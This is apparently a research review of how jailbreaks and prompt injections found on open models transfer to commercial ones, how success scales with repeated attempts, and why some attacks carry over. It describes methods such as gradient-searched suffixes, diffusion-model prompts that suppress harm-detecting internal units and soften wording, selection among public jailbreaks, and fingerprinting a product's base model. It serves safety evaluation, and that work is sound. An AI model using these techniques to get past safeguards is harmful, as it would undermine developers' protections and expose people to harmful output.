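Meade and colleagues challenged the idea of a universal suffix in their 2024 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* ("trigger" is another word for this kind of added text). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Guiding not Forcing* as one of several findings that prompts from gradient search often fail to work consistently on other models, and they found the same in their own tests.

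Yang and colleagues used two surrogate models separately, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. On each, they used 20 requests to develop one piece of added text, then tested it on 200. A trained classifier judged the replies, and they ran everything three times. With a lightly improved version of the original search, the text developed on Llama 3 succeeded on 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 5.8% of requests to GPT-4.

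They then loosened the goal of the search so that it no longer required an exact opening for the reply. Success on GPT-3.5 rose to 72.2%, or 80.2% with Llama 2 as the surrogate. On GPT-4 it rose to 13.5%, or 16.7% with Llama 2. The improved search more than doubled transfer to GPT-4, but the prompts still failed on at least five requests out of six.

With Llama 3 as the surrogate, success on the five open targets varied just as much. The improved text worked on 88.2% of requests to Vicuna and 10.7% of those to Google's Gemma-7B. GPT-3.5 was far easier to attack than Gemma, so keeping a model's parameters secret evidently doesn't protect it from prompts developed elsewhere.

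The tests by Yang and colleagues also show how much results can vary between runs. The 46.8% for GPT-3.5 is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. The result from a study that reports one suffix from one run could easily be well above or below what the method usually achieves.

In *TAO-Attack* (March 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues reported a stronger search that penalises both refusals and replies that only appear to comply. They developed a single suffix on Vicuna-7B with 25 requests and took one reply per test request, again with randomness turned off. They judged the replies strictly, using a list of refusal phrases to remove obvious failures, GPT-4 Turbo to check the rest for real harm, and people to review whatever passed.

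The suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for the original search. It rarely worked on newer models, succeeding on 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. Every rate in this test is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a set of about 50 requests, so the Gemini 2 Flash result may be just two successes. The test set also included the 25 requests that Xu and colleagues had used to develop the suffix, so even these low rates are probably slightly inflated.

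Xu and colleagues' attack lost most of its success when they used one suffix for every request and moved it to a newer closed model. The search itself was not the problem, because it succeeded every time on all three of their main targets when they ran it directly on open models and let it find a new suffix for each request.

### Transfer between open models, and a small test on Grok

A May 2026 survey of jailbreaks by Feiyue Xu, Hongsheng Hu and colleagues covers a wider range of methods. It shares its short title, *SoK*, with the survey of prompt injection. The researchers created prompts with thirteen attacks against four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then tried the prompts on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Average success on these new targets ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the attack.

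All three targets are open models, and one of the sources is closed, so these figures can't show how well an outsider would do against a commercial service. They do show that the direction of transfer matters. The survey divides an attack's success rate on the new target, $\eta$, by its rate on the source, $\alpha$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

For PAIR, the method in which an attacker model revises its failed prompts, this ratio averaged 1.34, meaning its prompts worked more often on models they were not written for. The survey's explanation is that a prompt can fail on a well-defended source model and still work on a weaker target. An outsider who practises on a small open model and then attacks a leading commercial one usually has to transfer prompts from a weaker model to a better-defended one.

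Success between open models is also a poor guide to success on closed ones. The best of the thirteen attacks in the transfer test averaged 43.4%, but when the researchers ran the same method against closed models, it succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5, 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to another attack, which disguises a harmful request as an ordinary task. That attack averaged 32.3% between models in the transfer test but succeeded on 79.5% of requests when aimed at Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly.

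Many jailbreaks are already public, so someone without expertise mainly needs to know which one to use. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. A program picks one of 70 known jailbreaks, tries it on a harmful request and checks whether it works. It then becomes more likely to pick the ones that have worked before.

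In June 2026, Shukla and colleagues reported that a preference learned on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for choosing among existing jailbreaks gave a 21% success rate on xAI's Grok. Transferring such a preference falls somewhere between transferring prompts and transferring an attacker. They describe the work as a small, preliminary case study, and Grok's results varied considerably with its settings and the time of day.

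Preferences transferred much better between open models. A preference learned on Gemma-3-12B succeeded on 87% of requests to the larger Gemma-3-27B, two percentage points less than a preference learned on the larger model. A preference learned on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on between 83% and 91% of requests to several models from other developers.

However, the requests in this study were unusually easy. Even without a jailbreak, the fifteen open models gave harmful replies 44% of the time on average, according to a judge that was right on 94.7% of labelled examples. Part of the high success on open models, and perhaps part of the 21% on Grok, may therefore not be due to the jailbreaks.

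A preference learned on one model can also lead an attacker to choose the wrong jailbreak for another. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one of the jailbreaks that did best on most other models succeeded only 6% of the time. When the program learned on gpt-oss-20b itself, it found less obvious choices and reached 49%. An attacker who had practised only on Llama might well have missed those choices.

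### Replays against OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's work on GPT-Red helps to show whether a stored attack keeps working when the target changes. However, the attacks are mostly prompt injections, and Wallace and colleagues developed them against OpenAI's own models, which outsiders can't use in the same way.

In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The successful attacks did not always transfer. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to study each opponent and adapt to it. They do not give an overall transfer rate in the text, so the experiment shows that some attacks were specific to one model, but not that most were.

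OpenAI also saved attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against versions of GPT that it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, which fits the survey's finding that prompts work better when they move to a weaker model. This comparison doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, since a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 40% to 80% would both count as doubling. Newer models may also have resisted partly because OpenAI had been using similar attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2.

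OpenAI replayed a set of injections against GPT-5.6 that people had written for a competition in 2025, and none worked. The automatic grader reported one success, but that was a mistake. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenario, and could test them on the model first, it still succeeded less than 4% of the time.

Other stored attacks remained more effective. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, along with some types of task it had left out of training. GPT-5.6's success rate in defending itself on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures probably reflect errors in the labels or scoring, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Even so, the competition results do not show that a newer model makes every old prompt useless.

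### High success rates from a diffusion model

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, August 2026) reported much higher transfer to fairly recent closed models. The surrogate was LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. It can therefore start from a harmful answer and fill in a prompt that might have produced it.

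The researchers identified a small set of internal units in LLaDA that respond to harmful requests. As the model fills in a prompt, their method favours words that activate these units less. It also rewords the request so that its intent is less obvious. All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, and the target model receives only the finished prompts.

Dumitrescu and colleagues sent each target up to five prompts per request and counted a success if any of the five worked. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-4B, was the judge. They used 1,000 requests from one public collection and 100 from another:

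| Target | JailBreakV-28K (1,000 requests) | StrongREJECT (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 52.4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 69.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.3% | 71% |

All four targets are small, cheap members of their families, so we can't infer from these results how the largest models of the same generation would have done. The choice of requests also strongly affected the results for some targets. The success rate on Claude 4.5 Haiku was 20 percentage points lower on the second collection of requests than on the first, while the rates on the two Gemini models barely changed.

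A smaller test on 100 requests measured the effect of each part of the method. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompts from the diffusion model succeeded 23% of the time with neither rewording nor internal guidance. Rewording raised this to 53%, and adding guidance raised it to 84%. On Llama-3-8B the figures were 6%, 43% and 86%. Guidance clearly contributes, and so does rewording the request, which is a much simpler step.

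That step makes the judge especially important, because a target that receives a softened request may give a softened answer, which could be less useful than the one originally requested. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that their prompts could drift toward harmless questions, so they put fixed text around the generated parts to limit this. The reported rates still depend on how well a 4-billion-parameter classifier can tell a harmful answer from one that is only on the same subject.

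### Why the studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is over Gemini 2.0 Flash, where Xu and colleagues succeeded on 4% of requests and Dumitrescu and colleagues report 83.3%. The target's age can't explain the gap, because both studies name the same model, but almost everything else about the tests differed. Xu and colleagues used one suffix for every request, allowed one reply to each and had people check the successes. Dumitrescu and colleagues used a different collection of requests, wrote new prompts for each one and relied on an automatic judge.

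The number of attempts accounts for part of such gaps. If the five prompts for each request succeeded or failed independently and all requests were equally difficult, the 69.9% for GPT-5.4-Nano would correspond to a success rate of about 21% for a single prompt, and the 52.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to about 14%. Some requests are easier than others, so the true single-prompt rates are probably higher. The five-prompt rate is more relevant to an attacker who can try five times, but the single-prompt rate is the fairer comparison with a study that allowed one attempt.

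Age does seem to matter when the method stays roughly the same. Three of the studies tried the original gradient search, or a close variant, on models from OpenAI:

| Study | Surrogate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% (March 2023 version) |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 46.8% | 5.8% (November 2023 version) |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 | 57.3% | 6.7% (November 2023 version) |
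| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 1.5 | 30% | 0% (GPT-4 Turbo) |

Success rates on GPT-3.5 stayed between 30% and 57%, but on GPT-4 they fell from 34.5% to almost nothing in the later versions. This is consistent with OpenAI having made GPT-4 more resistant to such suffixes. The surrogates, requests and judges also changed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but stricter judging alone should have lowered the GPT-3.5 figures as well.

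Studies can report quite different success rates even when nominally the same attack is run directly on the same model. *SoK* reports that PAIR succeeded on 54.5% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Dumitrescu and colleagues cite 37.3% from an earlier paper. A similar gap of 17 percentage points between two transfer studies therefore doesn't need a deeper explanation.

Finally, some studies test a model alone, while others test a whole commercial service. The service may check requests before the model receives them, and may also check the replies. Shukla and colleagues say these checks make it hard to judge the safety of the underlying model, so their 21% on Grok is best read as a result for the service at the time. Wallace and colleagues left out OpenAI's other protections when they tested new injections, which they say inflates the success rate compared with what a real attacker would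 achieve.

### What this means for current commercial models

Recent evidence suggests that prompts found on open models can also work on newer, better-defended targets. Dumitrescu and colleagues got high success rates on small models from three leading companies without querying those models during the search. Their judge may have counted too many responses as successes, but most of those successes would have to be errors for the true rates to be as low as the 4% to 8% that Xu and colleagues found on older models.

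The evidence is much weaker that a single suffix can make every model comply with harmful requests. That approach worked reasonably well in 2023, and it still worked on GPT-3.5 in the 2026 test. It mostly failed on GPT-4 Turbo and the two Gemini models, even with a much better search. An outsider today would probably have to write prompts for each request and try several of them, which takes more work and gives the company more chances to notice.

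These studies don't establish whether prompts found on open models work on the largest current closed models. The newest closed models in the jailbreak tests are small versions, and companies have since released newer models. The results for GPT-5.6 are encouraging, but they concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and OpenAI had trained the model on attacks from the same source as some of the tests.

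A more informative test would use a company's largest model in the form customers use. Researchers would send the same harmful requests with and without the transferred prompts, and report success after one attempt and after several. People with relevant knowledge would check whether the answers were actually useful. The researchers would repeat the test after the company had updated its model, because a prompt is a much smaller problem if it works for a week rather than a year.

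## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail?

Differences in how studies count successful transfers explain only part of the variation in their transfer rates. Researchers have looked for other causes in the prompts, the models' internal workings, and how developers train the models. Most of this work requires access to a model's internals, so it uses open-weight models and provides only indirect evidence about commercial ones.

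### Strong prompts and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose that transfer depends on how well a prompt works on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent text. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten replies to each prompt from 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

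A prompt's strength is its average score over the ten replies. The average is much more informative than a single score, because for almost one prompt in five the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. On the target model, a prompt counted as a success if its best reply scored at least 0.5.

Similarity is harder to define. A model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of it. These lists differ in length from model to model, so Angell and colleagues compared which prompts each model places close together. They used 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in each model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in models A and B, their similarity is

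$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Two models that agree on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours score 50/150, or 0.33.

For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They measured this as the chance that a prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed, so 50% is no better than guessing. Strength was never a poor predictor between highly similar models, but it was sometimes good and sometimes poor between dissimilar ones. Similarity and predictive accuracy were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

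The paper shows this link in plots but doesn't report how much of the variation similarity explains. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation as loose. The measure also concerns how prompts rank rather than how often they succeed, so strength could rank them well for a target on which hardly any succeed. Because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer, their results can't explain why prompts transfer more easily from a well-defended model to a weak one than the other way round.

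Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more similar through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on another model's (the teacher's) answers. They used only answers to harmless prompts. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in two others. In all three pairs, attack prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than they had before distillation. When teacher and student came from the same family, distillation hardly changed their similarity.

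The distillation experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but it covers three model pairs with one training set-up, and distillation changes more than similarity. In the talk, Angell described a role-play jailbreak that worked very well on the student, Qwen-2.5-7B, but not on its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B. After distillation, the student mostly refused it too. Such prompts would no longer count as strong on the student, and excluding them would by itself raise the average success of the remaining prompts on the teacher. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the student learning to resist what the teacher already resisted.

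A listener at the talk raised a more basic objection. A model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way just before and just after refusal training, yet it would refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample, but replied that a link found with harmless prompts is more striking because those prompts have nothing to do with refusal.

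### The geometry of refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the suffixes that gradient search produces. To measure refusal, they relied on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that much of a model's tendency to refuse lies along a single direction in its internal representation.

To find this direction, researchers average the model's representations of many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

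$$v = \text{mean}(a_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(a_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $a$ is a prompt's representation, the list of numbers the model computes for it at a chosen layer. If the representation points strongly along $v$, the prompt registers as harmful and the model will probably refuse it. Arditi and colleagues found that adding $v$ to the representation of a harmless prompt makes a model refuse it, so the direction can cause refusal.

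Ball and colleagues tested four quantities that might predict whether a suffix found for one request also works on another:

- **Similarity of meaning** between the two requests.
- **Alignment**, or how strongly the new request points along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- **Push**, or how far the suffix moves the representation back along that direction, $a_{\text{request}} \cdot v - a_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot v$.
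- **Sideways shift**, or how far the suffix moves the representation in all other directions.

They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the models. The other three quantities together explained much more:

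| Suffixes found on | Tested on | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | 69% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 59% |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | 4% |

Push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where alignment mattered more. Sideways shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two after controlling for the other factors.

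Only the last two rows concern transfer between models, and the results there are weaker. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no quantity had a statistically significant effect in that direction. The account is therefore well supported within a model, but the evidence for transfer between models comes from one pair, and mostly from Llama 3.2 to Qwen.

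Push is also very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain, since a model should refuse less often when a suffix lowers its refusal signal. The regression doesn't address the harder problem of why the same string of gibberish lowers that signal in two models from different companies. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests to change their alignment, success changed in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

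Other kinds of jailbreak may work in a similar way to suffixes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted the typical change that one class of jailbreak causes inside a model and used it to make other classes less effective, which suggests that the classes partly share a mechanism. Angell is more doubtful and thinks the role-play and persuasion prompts that worked best in the 20-model study may not depend on the same mechanism as suffixes.

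### Fitting one model too closely

Yang and colleagues attribute failed transfer to the usual goal of gradient search, which is to make the model begin its reply with an exact phrase. Many harmful replies begin differently, and models vary in wording and layout. Llama 3, for example, tends to put the heading of each step in bold, while Llama 2 doesn't. A search for one exact opening can therefore overfit, producing text that exploits the source model's habits and need not work on another model.

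Yang and colleagues tested the idea by relaxing the requirements separately and then together. With Llama 3 as the source, average success on seven other models was 18.4% with the usual goal and 44.8% without the fixed opening. Relaxing only the demand for an exact match later in the sentence did not help (14.1%), but relaxing both requirements gave 50.3%. Lin (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, also concludes that optimised sequences succeed by overfitting the source model's parameters.

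However, the prompts also became much stronger on the source model, where success rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. The ratio of average success on the targets to success on the source barely changed, from 0.58 before the change to 0.59 after it, so greater strength could account for the whole improvement. With Llama 2 as the source, the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64, so those prompts do seem to have become less specific to their source. A ratio of averages is a crude test, but it suggests that overfitting and weakness on the source model are hard to separate, and that overfitting matters more for some sources than others.

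The overfitting account applies better to gibberish suffixes than to readable prompts from an attacker model, which no search has fitted token by token. A later version of the 20-model study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks asking the model to play a persona transfer far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Nobody fitted either kind to a particular model's parameters, so the difference must have another cause. The paper suggests that models understand ordinary language in similar ways but differ in how they handle ciphers.

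### Shared training

Commercial models may share weaknesses because they learn from overlapping collections of text and companies teach them refusal in broadly similar ways. The usual reasoning, given in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), is that networks trained on similar data with similar objectives give similar outputs for the same inputs, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead another.

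*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested the role of training data. The researchers used 25 data recipes and ran pretraining, the long first stage of training, three times for each, changing only the seed that determines the random choices in a run. They then gave each pretrained model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each, and the researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse prompts from the same set of 3,211.

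Models trained on the same data were only slightly more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained on different data, so the data doesn't seem to decide which jailbreaks work. The correlation between models' non-refusal rates was 0.811 when only the pretraining seed differed and 0.779 when the data differed too. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs when the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed.

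Much of a model's vulnerability to a particular jailbreak therefore seems to come from chance differences in its pretraining run. But correlations of about 0.8 are still high, so a prompt that often breaks one of these models tends to break the others too. This could be because all 150 models had the same safety training. Some prompts may also be harder for any model to refuse. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the safety training never varied. The models are also tiny by commercial standards, and a model that fails to refuse doesn't necessarily give harmful help.

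Shared safety training remains the least tested of these explanations. The distillation experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is the full explanation, because the student became more like its teacher in which attacks it resisted, even though it saw none of the teacher's refusals of harmful requests.

### Where the explanations conflict

In all four accounts, an attack can transfer if it exploits something the two models have in common, and can fail if it exploits a peculiarity of the source model. The accounts differ on what the models need to have in common.

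Gupta and colleagues argue that two models can share a weakness to text without any resemblance inside. They prove this for a simple case. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input. A second network computes exactly the same function with a rotated version of that representation. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both. But suppose an attacker adds numbers directly to the first network's representation and does the same to the second. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over has an average size of about

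$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B, that is just over 1%, and it is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. Attacks that fed numbers into a language model in place of words almost never transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on different data. Text suffixes could transfer more widely. In tests on models that also accept images, a single suffix could work every time on one model and never on another, so a shared type of input makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that the two networks behave identically, which real models don't.

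The way Angell and colleagues measured similarity explains most of the apparent contradiction with their findings. Rotating a representation doesn't change which prompts are close together, so their measure would treat the two networks in the proof as identical. The two papers may be describing much the same similarity, one through which prompts are close together inside the networks and the other through how the networks behave.

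The similarity and refusal-geometry accounts conflict more seriously. If one of two copies of a pretrained model received much more thorough refusal training, the copies' representations of harmless prompts would stay close. The similarity account therefore predicts that prompts that work well on the less-trained copy will also work well on the other. The refusal account predicts that many will fail, because the same push away from refusal may no longer be enough. The uneven transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen favours the refusal account, as does the general finding that prompts transfer poorly to better-defended models. But those models differ in many other ways, so an experiment on copies of a single model would be much more convincing.

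### Which deployed models are more exposed?

Companies that fine-tune an open-weight model and sell the result face the clearest risk. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from their pretrained model, so an outsider who has only the public model can prepare prompts that work on the private one. This fits the results on the 13 Llama versions and the finding that a new safety-training seed usually leaves the best template unchanged. The similarity account also predicts it. Even an overfitted suffix could carry over, because the fine-tuned model may keep the quirks that the suffix exploits.

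An adapted model doesn't always inherit the original's vulnerabilities. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adapts a model to defeat searches for suffixes, and reports almost no transfer in either direction between the original and adapted versions. *One Leak Away* proposes a defence that acts on the inherited representations and greatly weakens the paper's own attack without harming ordinary performance. Both defences change the model specifically to resist attacks, so their results give no reason to expect the same effect from fine-tuning a model for, say, customer service.

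The evidence on distilled models is more mixed. If similarity between models helps attacks transfer, a company that trains its model on an open model's answers makes the open model a better surrogate for its own. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests that its results may be due to the student magnifying unnoticed weaknesses in its teacher, but doesn't measure this. Resistance can also pass from teacher to student, as it did with the student that learned to refuse a role-play jailbreak. A deployer should therefore expect a distilled model to share some of its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, and should test it against attacks that work on the teacher.

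A company that trains its own model from scratch is probably less exposed to transferred attacks, even if its data closely resembles that of an open model. The best attack on the open model will often not be the best one on the company's model. This helps against an attacker who tries one prompt, but much less against one who tries dozens, because the same prompts still tend to work on both models.

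Keeping a model's parameters secret protects its internals from direct attack, but it doesn't stop prompts that outsiders developed on another model. A company might also hide which open model its product is built on, but the product's behaviour can reveal it. In the study of 150 models, the pattern of refusals identified a model's pretraining run among 75 candidates every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough in 98% of cases. The study used a closed set of small models, and a commercial service with its own filters would be harder to identify. Ordinary answers also reveal information about a model. Angell and colleagues used only a teacher model's ordinary answers to make a student model more like it. Their teachers were all open models, so it is unknown how well this would work against a large commercial one.

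## How far can attack generation be scaled up?

An outsider with an attacker model can send more prompts to the same target, reuse the attacker on other targets, or let it hold longer conversations. All of these can raise the success rate, though repetition raises it much less than one would expect from simple arithmetic. A large campaign also costs money, attracts attention and produces more replies than anyone can read.

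### What repetition buys

The formula for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success. Applied to a whole benchmark, it treats every case as equally hard, and the result can be badly wrong. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tested a trained attacker model on 560 prompt-injection cases against GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The attacker wrote ten injections for each case, and 21.4% of all injections worked. From that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in $1-0.786^{10}$, or about 91%, of cases, but the measured figure was 47.3%.

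All the successes came from about half of the cases. In those cases, an average of 45% of the ten injections worked (21.4% divided by 47.3%). Most extra attempts are therefore wasted, either because an earlier attempt had already worked or because nearly every attempt on that case fails.

Difficulty depends partly on the kind of task. The cases involve an AI agent that works on the code-hosting site GitHub, runs everyday errands or shops online. Success within ten attempts was 80% for GitHub, 47% for everyday tasks and 15% for shopping. Applying the formula to each group separately and averaging the results gives about 67%. Differences between the groups therefore explain a little over half of the gap between 91% and 47%, and differences between cases within each group explain the rest.

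A case that is hard for one attacker may not be hard for another. If an attacker keeps using the same trick, ten attempts at a case do little more than test that trick ten times. A second attacker that uses different tricks could succeed where a hundred more attempts by the first would fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single $p$ with a range of chances that differ from request to request. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts $N$, this gives

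$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The more of them there are, the smaller $\alpha$ is and the more slowly success rises. Under the simple formula, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts shrinks exponentially. Here, ten times as many attempts only divide that share by $10^{\alpha}$.

An $\alpha$ of about 0.2 reproduces both figures for GPT-6-Luna. With that value, the success rate would be roughly 67% after 100 attempts and 79% after 1,000, while the simple formula gives practically 100% in both cases. This is only an illustration, because two measurements can't test a curve with two adjustable parameters. Also, Feng and colleagues developed their method for jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

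The method worked well in the paper's own tests, which covered three attacks on two models, with 159 harmful requests and two judges. Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's own measured rate gave an average error of 12.04 points. That approach predicts a zero success rate for any request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a less than 1% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

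On OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, the three attacks reached success rates of 75%, 93% and almost 100% after 1,000 attempts, according to one of the judges. The 93% attack started behind the 75% attack but overtook it within 15 attempts. Ranking attacks by their success on the first attempt can therefore mislead a developer about which is most dangerous over many attempts.

Researchers disagree about what happens at still larger numbers of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier findings that average success follows a power law in the number of attempts, both for jailbreaks and for mathematical problems. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues instead that the exponent drifts upwards as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate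 success after very many attempts. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variants of each request and used it to predict results for 10,000. The tests used open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise to the numbers inside the language model, which an outsider can't do to a closed one.

Published figures for Anthropic's models show the same flattening in prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The simple formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, so it can fit a short test well and still greatly overestimate success in a longer one.

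The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Opus 4.6 is now fairly old, and Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

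A low success rate on a single attempt is also hard to interpret without the rates for repeated attempts. Using their stricter judge, Nguyen and colleagues counted no successes on undisguised requests to Llama 2 after one attempt at each, but successes on half of them after a hundred. No formula could have predicted the result after a hundred attempts from the result after one. According to VentureBeat, in late spring 2026 Anthropic was publishing injection results for up to 200 attempts, but OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

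How much this flattening limits an attacker depends on the goal. An attacker who wants one particular dangerous answer may fail even after a thousand attempts. But if the attacker plants injections on thousands of web pages and doesn't care which of them work, the number of successes grows in proportion to the number of attempts. At a success rate of 3% per attempt, 10,000 different targets would give about 300 successes, however unevenly those successes are distributed.

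### Reusing one attacker on many models

Searching for prompts separately for every request and every model is slow. A trained attacker model avoids much of that work if its skill carries over to new targets, which is called attacker transfer. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained an open model of only 4 billion parameters against several OpenAI models, then tried it without further training on six other models. Five came from commercial developers, and the sixth was an open-weight Qwen model with a defence that other researchers had designed against this kind of attack.

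They also tested GPT-5.6-Sol, which they describe as the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family. The attacker had trained against other models in that family, so Sol was a new but closely related target. The table compares the measured results with the simple formula's predictions.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts, formula | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | over 99.9% | 95.4% |
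| Qwen3.6-27B with added defence | 49.0% | 99.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 91% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 78% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 55% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 49% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

Before training, even with ten attempts, the same small model failed in every case on five of the six unfamiliar targets and succeeded in 0.2% of cases on the sixth, Muse-Spark-1.2. Training therefore produced nearly all of its ability, which extended well beyond the models it was trained against.

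All of these results are for prompt injection on a benchmark with invented tasks, not for jailbreaks. The attacker also knew what the user had asked the agent to do and where in the agent's material the injected text would appear, which a real attacker often would not. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page usually has to guess what visitors will ask their agents.

The attacker received no information about which model it was attacking, so it wrote the same kinds of injection for every target. In this study, attacker transfer and prompt transfer are therefore almost the same thing. Sending a single set of injections to all the models would probably have given about the same average results. The advantage of the trained attacker is that it can write suitable text for a new task without another search.

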